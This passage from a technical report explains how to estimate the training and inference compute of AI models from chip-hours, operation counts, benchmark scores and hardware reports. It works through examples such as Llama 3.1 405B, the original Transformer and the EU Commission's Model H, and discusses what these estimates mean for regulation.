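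Chip-hours may also include time in which no training took place. Over those 54 days, Meta's run stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults, although useful training still took up more than 90% of the time. A published MFU usually describes the speed while training is running, so an estimator has to allow for the stops separately. For Llama 3.1 405B, an MFU of 41% gives 4.5 x 10^25 FLOP without this correction. If useful training took exactly 90% of the time, the total is

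30.84 million x 3,600 seconds x 989 trillion FLOP/s x 0.41 x 0.9 = 4.05 x 10^25 FLOP

The detailed operation count was 4.06 x 10^25. The estimate's close match to this count is partly luck, because MFU varied between stages and Meta said only that useful training took more than 90% of the time.

The share of training time lost can be much smaller or much larger. ByteDance achieved 97% useful training time over three months on 9,600 chips. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, mentions a run that should have taken about 25 days at its MFU but lasted about 57. Applying that MFU to all 57 days would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 2.3.

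DeepSeek's hours seem to need no such correction. The technical report gives 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the published 2.664 million hours. The daily training speed reported by Zhao and colleagues gives almost the same total. This leaves practically no room for interruptions, so DeepSeek probably calculated the hours from the training speed instead of adding up elapsed time. The hours also exclude earlier research and experiments, which a bill for the whole cluster would include.

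When several programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each one's utilisation separately. For example, a chip might be training one model in FP16 while running inference for another in FP8. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format, here FP8, which may overestimate compute but is cautious for a regulator. They expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs, because the models compete for memory.

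A developer may also use different chips for different stages, such as pre-training and fine-tuning. The estimator then needs the chip-hours, peak rate and utilisation for each stage, because the combined hours are not enough to calculate the compute. Epoch AI excluded models with more than one type of chip from its analysis of hardware trends, but this removed only two models.

### Choosing between chip-hours and operation counts

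Erben and colleagues prefer the chip-hour method for regulation because it protects trade secrets, is simple, and works for any training technique. For example, chip-hours automatically include the compute AlphaGo Zero used to search through possible moves, whereas someone counting operations would have to know about the search and how much of it took place.

The method covers only hardware that the developer controls. If a developer buys training data generated by a closed model, the method misses the compute used to generate it, because that compute ran on another company's chips. The utilisation figure also has to match the type of work, since generating text usually has much lower utilisation than training on it. If a developer spent half of its chip-hours on training at 40% utilisation and half on generating answers at 10%, the average would be 25%, and applying 40% to all the hours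 would overestimate total compute by 60%.

A developer that reports chip-hours discloses less about how it built its model, because the resulting total gives a rough idea of parameters multiplied by tokens but not of either number separately. Cloud companies that rent out the chips could confirm how many were used and for how long without seeing the model. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip.

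The main drawback is that a chip-hour total does not show how much compute each technique used. To measure each one separately, a developer would have to run it on its own chips, which could slow communication. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against definitions of training compute that exclude particular techniques. But their own test excludes reusable synthetic data, and the European Commission excludes the training of reward models. If a developer does the excluded work on the same chips as the main training run, it has to estimate that work's compute another way, most likely by counting operations, and subtract it.

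Epoch AI's preference for counting operations is compatible with the advice from Erben and colleagues, because the two methods suit people with different access to information. A regulator can demand a developer's logs and MFU, while Epoch AI often has to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI can avoid that guess by counting operations if a language model's parameter and token counts are published. For a closed model, hardware information may be all that is available.

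A regulator that relies on chip-hours alone would have trouble checking the utilisation figure it receives. Suppose a developer's chips could in theory have performed 3 x 10^25 FLOP during a training run. At an MFU of 30%, training would have used 9 x 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but at 40% it would have used 1.2 x 10^25, which is above it. Both MFU values are plausible for a large run, and the usual way to tell which is correct is to count the model's operations. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the chip-hour estimate with the result of the short rule, and making a more detailed count if the two differ significantly.

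## Comparing estimates with published training-compute figures

Published training-compute totals, against which other estimates are checked, are usually estimates too. Developers rarely run a profiler for a whole training run, so they count operations or use chip-hours, as outsiders do, though with better information. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods only approximate the true amount, because driver settings, compilers and the chip's instruction set all affect how many operations a chip executes. An outsider's estimate may match the published figure only because it repeats the developer's calculation.

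Few developers report training compute, and Erben and colleagues note that those who do often don't explain how they calculated it. Recalculating the figure can reveal the method. If six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens gives exactly the published total, the developer most likely used that formula.

*It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models entirely on synthetic text, estimates that producing its final text collection took 4.4 x 10^21 FLOP, based on 6,145 H100-hours from the cluster's logs and an assumed utilisation of 20%. At 40% utilisation, the total would double. The paper compares its figure with the 7.2 x 10^23 FLOP reported for Llama 3 8B and finds a 164-fold difference. But 7.2 x 10^23 is exactly what the short rule gives for 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The paper is therefore comparing a chip-hour estimate with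 an operation count, and any error in the assumed utilisation also affects the 164-fold figure.

### Twenty-three models estimated in both ways

The main evidence on how well the two methods agree comes from Epoch AI's data on 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to use both. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates for a model differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Regressing one set of estimates on the other gave an R-squared of 0.897, where 1 would mean all the points lie on a straight line.

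The standard deviation is large for such a small average. If each ratio is the higher estimate divided by the lower one, it can't be less than 1, so an average of 1.4 with this much spread requires at least one pair to differ by a factor of about 2.5. Most pairs probably agree closely while a few are far apart. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work by Epoch AI in which the methods differed by a factor of two at most, but that factor looks more like a rule of thumb than a limit.

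The R-squared is less informative, because it would be the same if one method always gave twice the other's result. The sample is also small. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts its database at over 3,700 models in November 2026, so the 23 are well under 1% of it. They also come from unusually open developers, so it is unknown how well the methods agree for secretive ones.

The average gap is wider than the 30% error that the European Commission allows, but a provider that reports the higher estimate may still be within the margin. This is safer than reporting the lower one because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure. Suppose the two methods give 10 and 14 units. A provider that reports 14 is within the margin even if 10 is correct, because 30% of 14 is 4.2. If it reports 10 and the correct figure is 14, it is off by 4 units when the margin is only 3.

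Erben and colleagues would instead have providers report both estimates and let the regulator average them. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text but the harmonic mean in their annex on measurement. The harmonic mean is twice the product of the two estimates divided by their sum. The table shows both averages as multiples of the lower estimate.

| Higher estimate divided by lower | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
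|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 |

The choice between the geometric and harmonic mean hardly matters at the average gap between estimates, but it can decide a close case. For example, estimates of 8 x 10^24 and 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP have a geometric mean just above 10^25 and a harmonic mean just below it. However large the gap, the harmonic mean is never more than twice the lower estimate. A developer that understated one of its two figures would therefore benefit more from the harmonic mean, so the geometric mean is the better choice for a regulator.

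Averaging two estimates works best when both measure the same thing and neither is obviously wrong. When the gap between them has a known cause, such as chip-hours that include other work, it is better to correct for that than to average. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of up to a factor of two as normal and a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. Between these limits, a regulator would have to ask for the inputs and look for the cause.

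### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a total of 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP for this model, exactly what the short rule gives. The paper also calls this total the training budget, so Meta may have chosen it before training began. Agreement between the total and the token count therefore confirms only that the multiplication is correct.

Chip-hours provide a more useful check. Dividing each operation count by the 30.84 million H100-hours in Meta's model card gives the implied average speed per chip, which can be compared with the speeds Meta reports.

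| Source | Speed per chip, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Published total divided by chip-hours | 342 trillion |
| Detailed operation count divided by chip-hours | 366 trillion |
| Meta's reported speeds during training | 380 to 430 trillion |

At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the speed Meta reports for its main configuration of 16,384 chips, the chip-hours would give 4.4 x 10^25 FLOP, 17% more than the published total. The computation used to compare tokens in attention accounts for about 7 percentage points of this gap. Interruptions, which took up less than 10% of the time, account for some of the rest, but it is unclear how much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. If that is right, part of the remaining gap must come from something else, such as hours spent on later training stages.

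The published total, the detailed operation count and the chip-hour estimate are within 20% of each other, which is good agreement for a run of this size. The agreement is partly independent evidence, since the chip-hours presumably came from Meta's job records, not its token count. The speeds are less independent because Meta had to count the model's operations to calculate them.

### The original Transformer

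"Attention Is All You Need" reports 2.3 x 10^19 FLOP for training its larger translation model, more than twice the corrected layer-by-layer count of 9.7 x 10^18. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's sustained speed, rather than counting operations. Eight Nvidia P100s ran for 3.5 days, or 2.42 million chip-seconds, so the published figure implies 9.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

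The assumed speed is roughly the P100's peak rate for 32-bit numbers, so the calculation in effect assumes 100% utilisation. Dividing the layer count by the chip-seconds gives 4.0 trillion FLOP/s, or 42% of the assumed speed, which is an ordinary utilisation for a large training run. This difference in utilisation explains the whole gap between the layer count, which gives the computation the model needed, and the published total, which is close to what the chips could have done in that time.

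The paper's smaller model, with a width of 512, shows the same pattern. It trained for 12 hours on the same eight chips, and its published total is 3.3 x 10^18 FLOP. It has about 63 million parameters, calculated from its dimensions, and it processed 2.5 billion tokens on each side of the translation, so the short rule gives 9.5 x 10^17 FLOP. The implied utilisation is only 29%, perhaps because smaller matrices use less of the chips' capacity. The larger model took ten times as much compute as the smaller one by operation count, but only seven times as much by the published totals.

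Comparing totals from different sources can therefore mislead. Vaswani and colleagues list 9.6 x 10^18 FLOP for ConvS2S, a rival translation system. That is almost the same as the layer-based estimate for the Transformer, 9.7 x 10^18 FLOP, but less than half the Transformer's published total. The comparison with the published total is fairer because both numbers come from chip time, but it still depends on the speed assumed for each system's chips.

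The case also shows that a check against chip time can miss an error of a third in the operation count. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count of operations, which used the wrong input width for attention, came to 6.97 x 10^18 FLOP. This implies a utilisation of 30%, also within the range that Epoch AI considers typical.

### The Commission's Model H

The two methods appear to disagree by a factor of ten in one of the European Commission's eight worked examples. The example, Model H, is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on 80 GB H100s. The Commission assumes a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, which gives 6.5 x 10^23 FLOP.

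The Commission does not name the model, but the description matches Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, a model card that lists 370,000 hours on the same type of chip. The card also gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, so the short rule gives

6 x 1.23 billion x 9 trillion = 6.6 x 10^22 FLOP

Model H has the highest compute total of the Commission's eight examples when estimated from chip-hours, but it would have the lowest if estimated from tokens. The two estimates would agree only if utilisation were 5%, far below the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider normal.

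Attention explains only a little of this gap. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with a width of 2,048, so attention adds about 22% to the short rule's estimate at a context of 8,192 tokens. If Meta used long texts for 5% of the data, as it did for the 405B model, attention would add nearly 40%, and a sevenfold gap would remain.

The Commission's guidelines include a test for when the short rule is accurate enough, but the test would not flag Llama 3.2 1B. According to a footnote, a model is large enough for the rule if it has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. The test should use the model's width instead of its parameter count. One-twelfth of 131,072 tokens is about 11,000, and every modern language model has more parameters than that. Llama 3.2 1B's width is 2,048, well below 11,000, so at that context length the rule would miss most of the compute.

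The 3-billion-parameter model on the same card gives a better clue to the missing compute. It has 2.6 times as many parameters but took 460,000 hours, only 24% more. If both models trained on 9 trillion tokens, the larger one needed an extra 1.07 x 10^23 FLOP and 90,000 extra chip-hours. That implies 33% utilisation for the extra work, which is quite normal. At the same rate, the 1B model's own training would have taken about 56,000 hours. The other 314,000 hours would then have gone to work that took about as long for both models.

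Distillation is the most likely explanation. During pre-training, Meta used outputs from two teacher models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as targets for every token. Running the teachers takes the same compute regardless of the student's size. At 33% utilisation, 314,000 chip-hours would be enough for forward passes on 9 trillion tokens through a model of about 20 billion parameters. That size is between those of the two teachers, which is consistent with the smaller teacher processing most of the data and the larger one only some of it.

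This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because there are only two models and a straight line fits any two points. The card also lists 86,000 hours for generating the teachers' outputs separately from the training hours, so the 370,000 training hours exclude at least some of that work. Other possible causes are several rounds of post-training, in which the model generated answers and many were discarded, and time the chips spent waiting for data.

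The correct total depends partly on whether the teachers' forward passes count. Without them, it is probably close to 7 x 10^22 or 9 x 10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's indicator of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. If all 370,000 GPU-hours count and ran at 33% utilization, the total is about 4.4 x 10^23 FLOP, which is above it. The geometric mean of the two original estimates, 2.1 x 10^23 FLOP, would be a poor compromise because it fits neither definition.

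The Commission used the eight examples to justify that indicator, and the doubt about Model H weakens the justification only slightly. Replacing Model H's total with 6.6 x 10^22 lowers the median of the eight from about 1.55 x 10^23 to 1.4 x 10^23.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could make a third estimate by calculating chip-hours from the energy used in training. This would help only if the energy was metered. Meta's card lists emissions of 107 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the 1B model and 133 for the 3B model, or 0.29 kilograms per chip-hour for both. According to the card, Meta calculated these emissions from training time and the chips' peak power, so working backwards from the 1B figure would return the original 370,000 hours.

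### Open models with both tokens and chip-hours

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering whether to train their own model, lists tokens and chip-hours for several open models. Both figures are available for the four models below. The last column shows the utilisation at which the chip-hour estimate would equal the short rule's estimate, using the 16-bit peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s shared by all these chips.

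| Model | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Short rule, FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 2.788 million | 3.3 x 10^24 | 33% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 6.1 trillion | 1.376 million | 1.2 x 10^24 | 24% |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | 200 billion | 76,160 | 8.4 x 10^22 | 31% |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B | 200 billion | 1,350 | 1.1 x 10^22 | 225% |

The two SEA-LION models are versions of Llama and Gemma with further training for Southeast Asian languages, so their token and hour figures cover only that further training.

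The utilisation in the last row is impossible, since no chip can exceed its peak rate. Even measured against the 8-bit peak, it would be 112%. The 1,350 hours may cover only a short fine-tuning stage, while the 200 billion tokens belong to the longer stage before it. Or 1,350 may be the running time of the whole eight-chip server, in which case the true number would be 10,800 chip-hours and utilisation would be a believable 28%. An outsider who had only the chip-hours would have no reason to suspect a problem and might underestimate the compute by a factor of five or more.

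Olmo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a low but possible utilisation. Its chip-hours equal 1,024 chips running for exactly 56 days, so the developers probably multiplied the cluster size by the calendar time. A figure calculated this way includes restarts, evaluations and any later stages that ran during those 56 days. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation would get 2.0 x 10^24 FLOP, about 1.7 times the operation count. DeepSeek-V3 has a smaller mismatch of the same kind. The guide's 2.788 million hours include later training stages, while the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, which took 2.664 million hours.

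For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the guide lists 2.1 million H100-hours but no token count. At 40% utilisation, that would be 3.0 x 10^24 FLOP. The model has only about 5 billion active parameters, so by the short rule this would be enough compute to train it on 100 trillion tokens. Even 20% utilisation implies 50 trillion tokens, more than the highest count among the Commission's examples, 36 trillion. More likely, utilisation was even lower, or a large part of the hours went to reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

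Mixture-of-experts models like gpt-oss tend to have low utilisation. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured the effect on small models by comparing runs that differed only in the number of experts. Average model FLOP utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, and the median run with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as the matching run with one. Applying the single-expert figure to the 32-expert models would overestimate their compute by about 60%. The numbers may differ for the largest developers, who put much more work into fast software for these models, but utilisation measured on ordinary models is clearly a poor guide to utilisation in mixture-of-experts models.

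Some developers publish the number of training tokens but not the running time. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes two models trained on 4 trillion tokens with 3,072 "GPU tiles" of the Aurora supercomputer. One is an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, and the other has 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active. The short rule gives 2.4 x 10^22 FLOP for each. Without the running time, readers cannot check this figure against a hardware-based estimate. Each Aurora GPU consists of two tiles, so a hardware-based estimate that used a whole GPU's peak rate for each tile would be twice as high as it should be.

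### Estimating closed models from hardware reports

Developers of closed models often publish neither token counts nor chip-hours, so estimates depend on reports from third parties. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists outside estimates of 3.9 x 10^24 FLOP for Claude 2, 2.2 x 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5.0 x 10^25 for Gemini 1.5.

The GPT-4 figure is easy to reproduce. According to a report that Erben and colleagues cite, OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 A100s. With the usual two to four months of training and 30% to 50% utilisation, the total is 1.2 to 4.0 x 10^25 FLOP. The geometric mean of these bounds is 2.2 x 10^25, which matches the figure in Gupta and colleagues' table.

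This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is correct. Estimates that start from the same report about the cluster and use ordinary assumptions will be similar, so several matching estimates may all rest on one source. If the report is wrong about the number of chips, all the estimates based on it will be wrong by the same factor.

### Estimating closed models from benchmark scores

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to the scores of models whose compute is known. It fits a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens as scores approach the maximum. To test the method, it leaves out some scores and checks whether the estimates stay reasonable. Finally, it combines the result with whatever is known about the developer's hardware.

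The method is unreliable for models with very high scores because the curve flattens near the top. Suppose that on a hypothetical benchmark, a model trained with 3.2 x 10^24 FLOP scores 50% and one trained with ten times as much scores 88%. On an S-shaped curve through these points, raising a score from 73% to 75% increases the estimated compute by about 13%. Raising it from 95% to 97% increases the estimate by more than 80%, although rewording the prompt may be enough to change a score by two percentage points. Benchmarks therefore stop being useful for estimating compute once leading models have nearly solved them, and the estimator needs newer, harder benchmarks with scores from enough models of known compute.

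The method also attributes every improvement in scores to training compute. If a developer needs only a third as much compute as others to reach the same score, the estimate will be three times too high. Erben and colleagues point out that post-training can greatly improve particular abilities with little compute, and that some models score higher because they do more calculation when answering. Both would make the estimate too high unless the comparison models used the same techniques. The estimate can also be too low if a developer deliberately makes a model do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

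Using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute would also be circular, because Epoch AI calculated them by assuming such a relationship. Researchers who included them would find the assumed relationship and mistake it for evidence. Epoch AI therefore warns researchers to exclude them. The database records how Epoch AI estimated each model's compute, so users can filter these entries out.

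The same objection applies to some uses in regulation. The AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capabilities that are hard to measure. If a regulator infers compute from test scores, it has already measured capabilities, and converting them into FLOP only adds error. It makes more sense to compare the scores with the compute that the developer reported, as Erben and colleagues recommend. A model that does unusually well for its reported compute would prompt an investigation. But a more efficient training method could produce the same result as underreporting, so the comparison can identify models to investigate but can't show that a developer hid compute.

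### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence grade. Each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval, so the true value should fall outside the interval for about one entry in ten.

| Grade | Range | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 x 10^24 to 3 x 10^25 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
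| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 x 10^23 to 3.1 x 10^26 |

An estimate is graded "confident" if the developer reported the compute or published every input needed to calculate it. An estimate missing only the utilisation is usually "confident" too, because the typical range of 30% to 50% is narrow. Further guesses, for example about the number format, can lower the grade to "likely". Estimates that depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time are usually "speculative", as is the estimate for GPT-4.

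The grade applies to the whole entry, which may include the model's parameter count and dataset size as well as its training compute, and reflects whichever of the three is least certain. A model with well-documented training compute can therefore have a low grade because its dataset size is a guess. Someone who needs only the compute figure can check the notes on how Epoch AI obtained it.

Even the best grade is much less precise than the 30% margin that the Commission allows providers. That level of precision is reasonable for a database that tracks growth over many orders of magnitude, but it is less suited to deciding whether one model is above or below a threshold.

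Model H suggests that the "confident" range may be too narrow for some models. The Commission knew the chip and the chip-hours and assumed only the utilisation, which would normally be enough for Epoch AI's best grade. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the estimate is 4.0 x 10^23 to 6.6 x 10^23 FLOP. Even a third of the lower figure, 1.3 x 10^23, is twice what the short rule gives for the model's own training. The utilisation range comes from large, ordinary training runs, so it warrants less confidence for small models, distillation or reinforcement learning.

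### How much developers disclose

Gupta and colleagues noted in 2024 that most well-known commercial models had no published training compute, and they gave only third-party estimates for the closed models in their table. They also wrote that exact FLOP counts are available for open-source models by definition, but this conflicts with their own table, where they list Mistral as open-source and note that its developer had not disclosed training details. The number of training tokens cannot be determined from downloadable weights.

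Regulators may be able to get figures that the public cannot. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training, for example in FLOP, as well as the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The EU's AI Office can request these documents, but the Act does not require providers to publish them. According to the European Commission, providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. For a smaller open model, a voluntary model card like Meta's may therefore be the only record of its training compute.

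## Estimating the compute of inference

Anyone with an open model's weights can calculate or measure the compute needed to run it, whereas its model card may be the only public record of its training compute. The user can usually also count the tokens for a single request.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, as in training. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

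During prefill, the software saves the keys and values that attention calculates for every token in the KV cache. During decoding, the model calculates a query, key and value only for the newest token and reuses the saved keys and values for earlier tokens. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every token it writes.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how much text the world's chips could generate, counts two FLOP per active parameter for each token, plus the work of attention. For an ordinary transformer, its formula comes to

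FLOP per token = 2 x active parameters + 4 x layers x width x context length

The context length here is the number of tokens before the new one. The average token in a complete text has only half the text before it, so the 4 becomes the 2 used earlier for a forward pass in training.

Suppose a user sends 150 tokens to a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 7 billion parameters and gets 500 tokens back. Leaving attention aside, this takes

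2 x 7 billion x 650 = 9.1 x 10^12 FLOP

A model uses the same number of operations to read a token as to write one. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, typical for a model of this size, attention adds about 1%. Without the cache, the same request would take about 2.8 x 10^15 FLOP, some 300 times as much, so anyone profiling a model should first check whether the cache is on.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the answer, and many services hide these steps from the user. The table shows the same request with and without 10,000 reasoning tokens.

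| | Tokens | Parameters, FLOP | Attention, FLOP | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 650 | 9.1 x 10^12 | 0.1 x 10^12 | 9.2 x 10^12 |
| With reasoning | 10,650 | 149 x 10^12 | 30 x 10^12 | 179 x 10^12 |

With reasoning, the request takes 19 times as much compute. An outsider who counted only the visible tokens would miss 95% of it. Attention's share of the total also grows from 1% to 17%, because much more text precedes the later tokens.

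The extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. Research that Ord (2025) cites in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. By that rule, the 19-fold increase above would improve performance as much as 4 to 19 times more pre-training. But the gain depends heavily on the task. Ord expects it to be largest for problems with checkable answers or many steps, and notes that many techniques reach a point beyond which more inference doesn't help.

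### Why chip time misleads

Estimating inference from chip time can go badly wrong, because a chip that writes text for one user spends most of its time waiting for memory. For every new token, it has to read all the weights. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up 14 GB. A V100 reads about 900 GB per second, so it can write at most

900 / 14 = about 64 tokens per second

At 14 billion FLOP per token, generating the answer uses 0.9 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.7% of the chip's peak of 125 trillion. Prefill for the 150-token prompt could take as little as 17 milliseconds, because the chip reads the weights once and uses them for all 150 tokens. Writing the 500-token answer takes almost eight seconds. A chip-hour estimate that assumed 40% utilisation, an ordinary value for training, would give 3.9 x 10^14 FLOP for this request, which is too high by a factor of more than 40.

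Services avoid most of this waste by batching, which means processing many users' requests at once. The chip then reads the weights once per step and uses them to generate one token for every user. But it must also read each user's separate KV cache at every step. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the cache uses half a megabyte per token of context. The table assumes 400 tokens of context per user, the average over the example request, and memory running at full speed.

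| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 GB | 63 | 63 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 15.7 GB | 459 | 57 | 5% |
| 32 | 20.7 GB | 1,390 | 43 | 16% |

The FLOP per token are nearly the same in every row, but the chip time per token falls by a factor of 22. Each user waits somewhat longer, which limits how far a service can reduce chip time this way.

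The caches also limit utilisation. Writing a token takes about 67 FLOP for every byte of that user's cache, but the V100 needs 139 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so utilisation could not exceed about 48% even with unlimited memory and an enormous batch. Long texts reduce utilisation much further. At 10,000 tokens of context, one cache takes up 5.2 GB, and a V100 with 32 GB of memory has room for only three such caches beside the weights.

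Epoch AI modelled the same trade-off on current hardware, using the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Each prompt has 8,000 tokens and each answer has 1,000. Reading the prompt takes about a millisecond of arithmetic per user. Loading the weights 1,000 times to write the answers takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share them, and the caches add half a millisecond per user.

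Arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decoding, so operators overlap them. While the chips load data from memory to generate some users' answers, they also process other users' prompts. With this overlap, Epoch AI finds that the rack reaches its highest throughput at about 870 simultaneous users, or only 130 if prompts have 25,000 tokens. The 870 figure is uncertain because the essay gives the arithmetic time for decoding as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another. Using 0.3 would raise the figure to almost 1,090.

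Epoch AI then compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same basic architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the rack's estimated throughput from over 600,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. Including prompt tokens, the rack would process 3.6 million tokens per second. At 64 billion FLOP per token, this would use 32% of the rack's peak arithmetic rate, not counting attention.

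Utilisation in inference can be below 1% or similar to that of a training run, depending on the batch and the lengths of prompts and answers, so an estimator cannot assume a typical value. To estimate how many chips a service needs, a profile has to record memory traffic as well as FLOP, with separate figures for prefill and decoding. For each stage, dividing the FLOP by the chip's arithmetic rate and the bytes by its memory bandwidth gives two times, and the longer one is a reasonable first estimate of how long the stage takes.

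Electricity use cannot be calculated from FLOP alone either. Prashanthi and colleagues ran the same batch of 32 inputs through BERT on a small Nvidia computer at two power settings. The batch took 1.9 seconds at 62 watts and 16.7 seconds at 16 watts, so the slower run used more than twice as much energy for the same calculation.

### What changes the figure in practice

Mixture-of-experts models widen the gap between arithmetic and memory. Kimi K2.6 uses only its 32 billion active parameters to process each token, but different users' tokens go to different experts. At 4 bits per weight, the chips can serve one user by reading just the 16 GB of active parameters at each step. With a batch of about 100 users, they read nearly all 500 GB of weights at each step.

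Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model shrinks from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, and the V100's limit for a single user rises from 64 to about 257 tokens per second. The number of operations per token stays the same, so someone who inferred compute per token from speed would wrongly conclude that it had changed.

Speculative decoding saves time but adds operations. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. If the main model checks five tokens and keeps three, it uses two-thirds more FLOP per token of output, but it reads its weights once instead of three times. Epoch AI estimates that the technique triples decoding speed at a given batch size. It estimates a smaller gain in total throughput, a factor of 1.6 to 2, because the technique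 doesn't speed up the processing of prompts.

Kimi's attention makes a similar trade-off by storing keys and values in compressed form, which reduces memory traffic but takes three to four times as many attention FLOP per token in decoding. Closed models may use quite different designs. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the delay before the first token grew with the square of the context length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Delay is only indirect evidence of FLOP, but the difference is a reason not to apply the standard attention term to a closed model with long prompts.

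For agents, the biggest correction to the compute estimate is usually for prompt caching. An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each tool result leads to another call to the model, and each call includes everything that has happened so far. With prompt caching, the service keeps the keys and values between calls, so the model processes only what is new.

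Suppose an agent based on the 7-billion-parameter model starts with 5,000 tokens and makes 50 calls. In each call the model writes 500 tokens, and the tool then returns another 500.

| | Tokens processed | FLOP, including attention |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt caching | 1.5 million | 3.6 x 10^16 |
| Everything cached | 54,500 | 1.5 x 10^15 |

In this example, 98% of the input tokens come from the cache, which cuts the compute by a factor of 23. That share is realistic. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports cache hit rates above 95%. The benchmark replays real sessions, and according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison*, most of each request comes from the cache. Even with caching, the agent's task takes about 170 times as much compute as the short chat request.

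Token counts can also overstate how much compute agents use. Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, show that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). If most of the extra tokens come from a cache, computation with the model's weights increases by much less than a factor of 15, although attention still has to cover the whole context.

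### Images and audio

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it in each of several denoising steps. Every step requires at least one full pass through the network:

FLOP per image = FLOP per pass x passes per step x steps

Many image models make two passes per step, one with the user's prompt and one without, and use the difference to make the image follow the prompt more closely. For these models, an estimate that counts only one pass per step will be half what it should be.

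A hypothetical diffusion transformer with 2 billion parameters divides a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches and treats each patch as a token. Each pass takes 1.6 x 10^13 FLOP, excluding attention. With two passes per step and 50 steps, the image takes 1.6 x 10^15 FLOP, about 180 times as much as the chat request, although the model has less than a third as many parameters as the chat model.

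Doubling an image's height and width gives four times as many patches. The multiplications by weights then take four times as many FLOP, but attention takes 16 times as many because it compares every patch with every other. A profile at one size is therefore not enough to predict the compute at another. Compute rises linearly with the number of steps, so profiling with 10 steps and again with 20 separates the compute per step from work that the software does once per image, such as processing the prompt.

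For audio, clip length matters in the way image size does for images. Some speech generators write a fixed number of tokens per second of sound, so the rule for text applies. At 50 tokens per second, a model with 1 billion parameters would need 6 x 10^12 FLOP for a minute of speech, plus the compute for attention. Other audio models use diffusion, and their compute depends on both clip length and the number of diffusion steps. Some speech recognisers pad short clips to 30 seconds, so a five-second recording takes as much compute as a 30-second one. As Puri noted, such details are easier to measure than to derive.

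### From a request to a service

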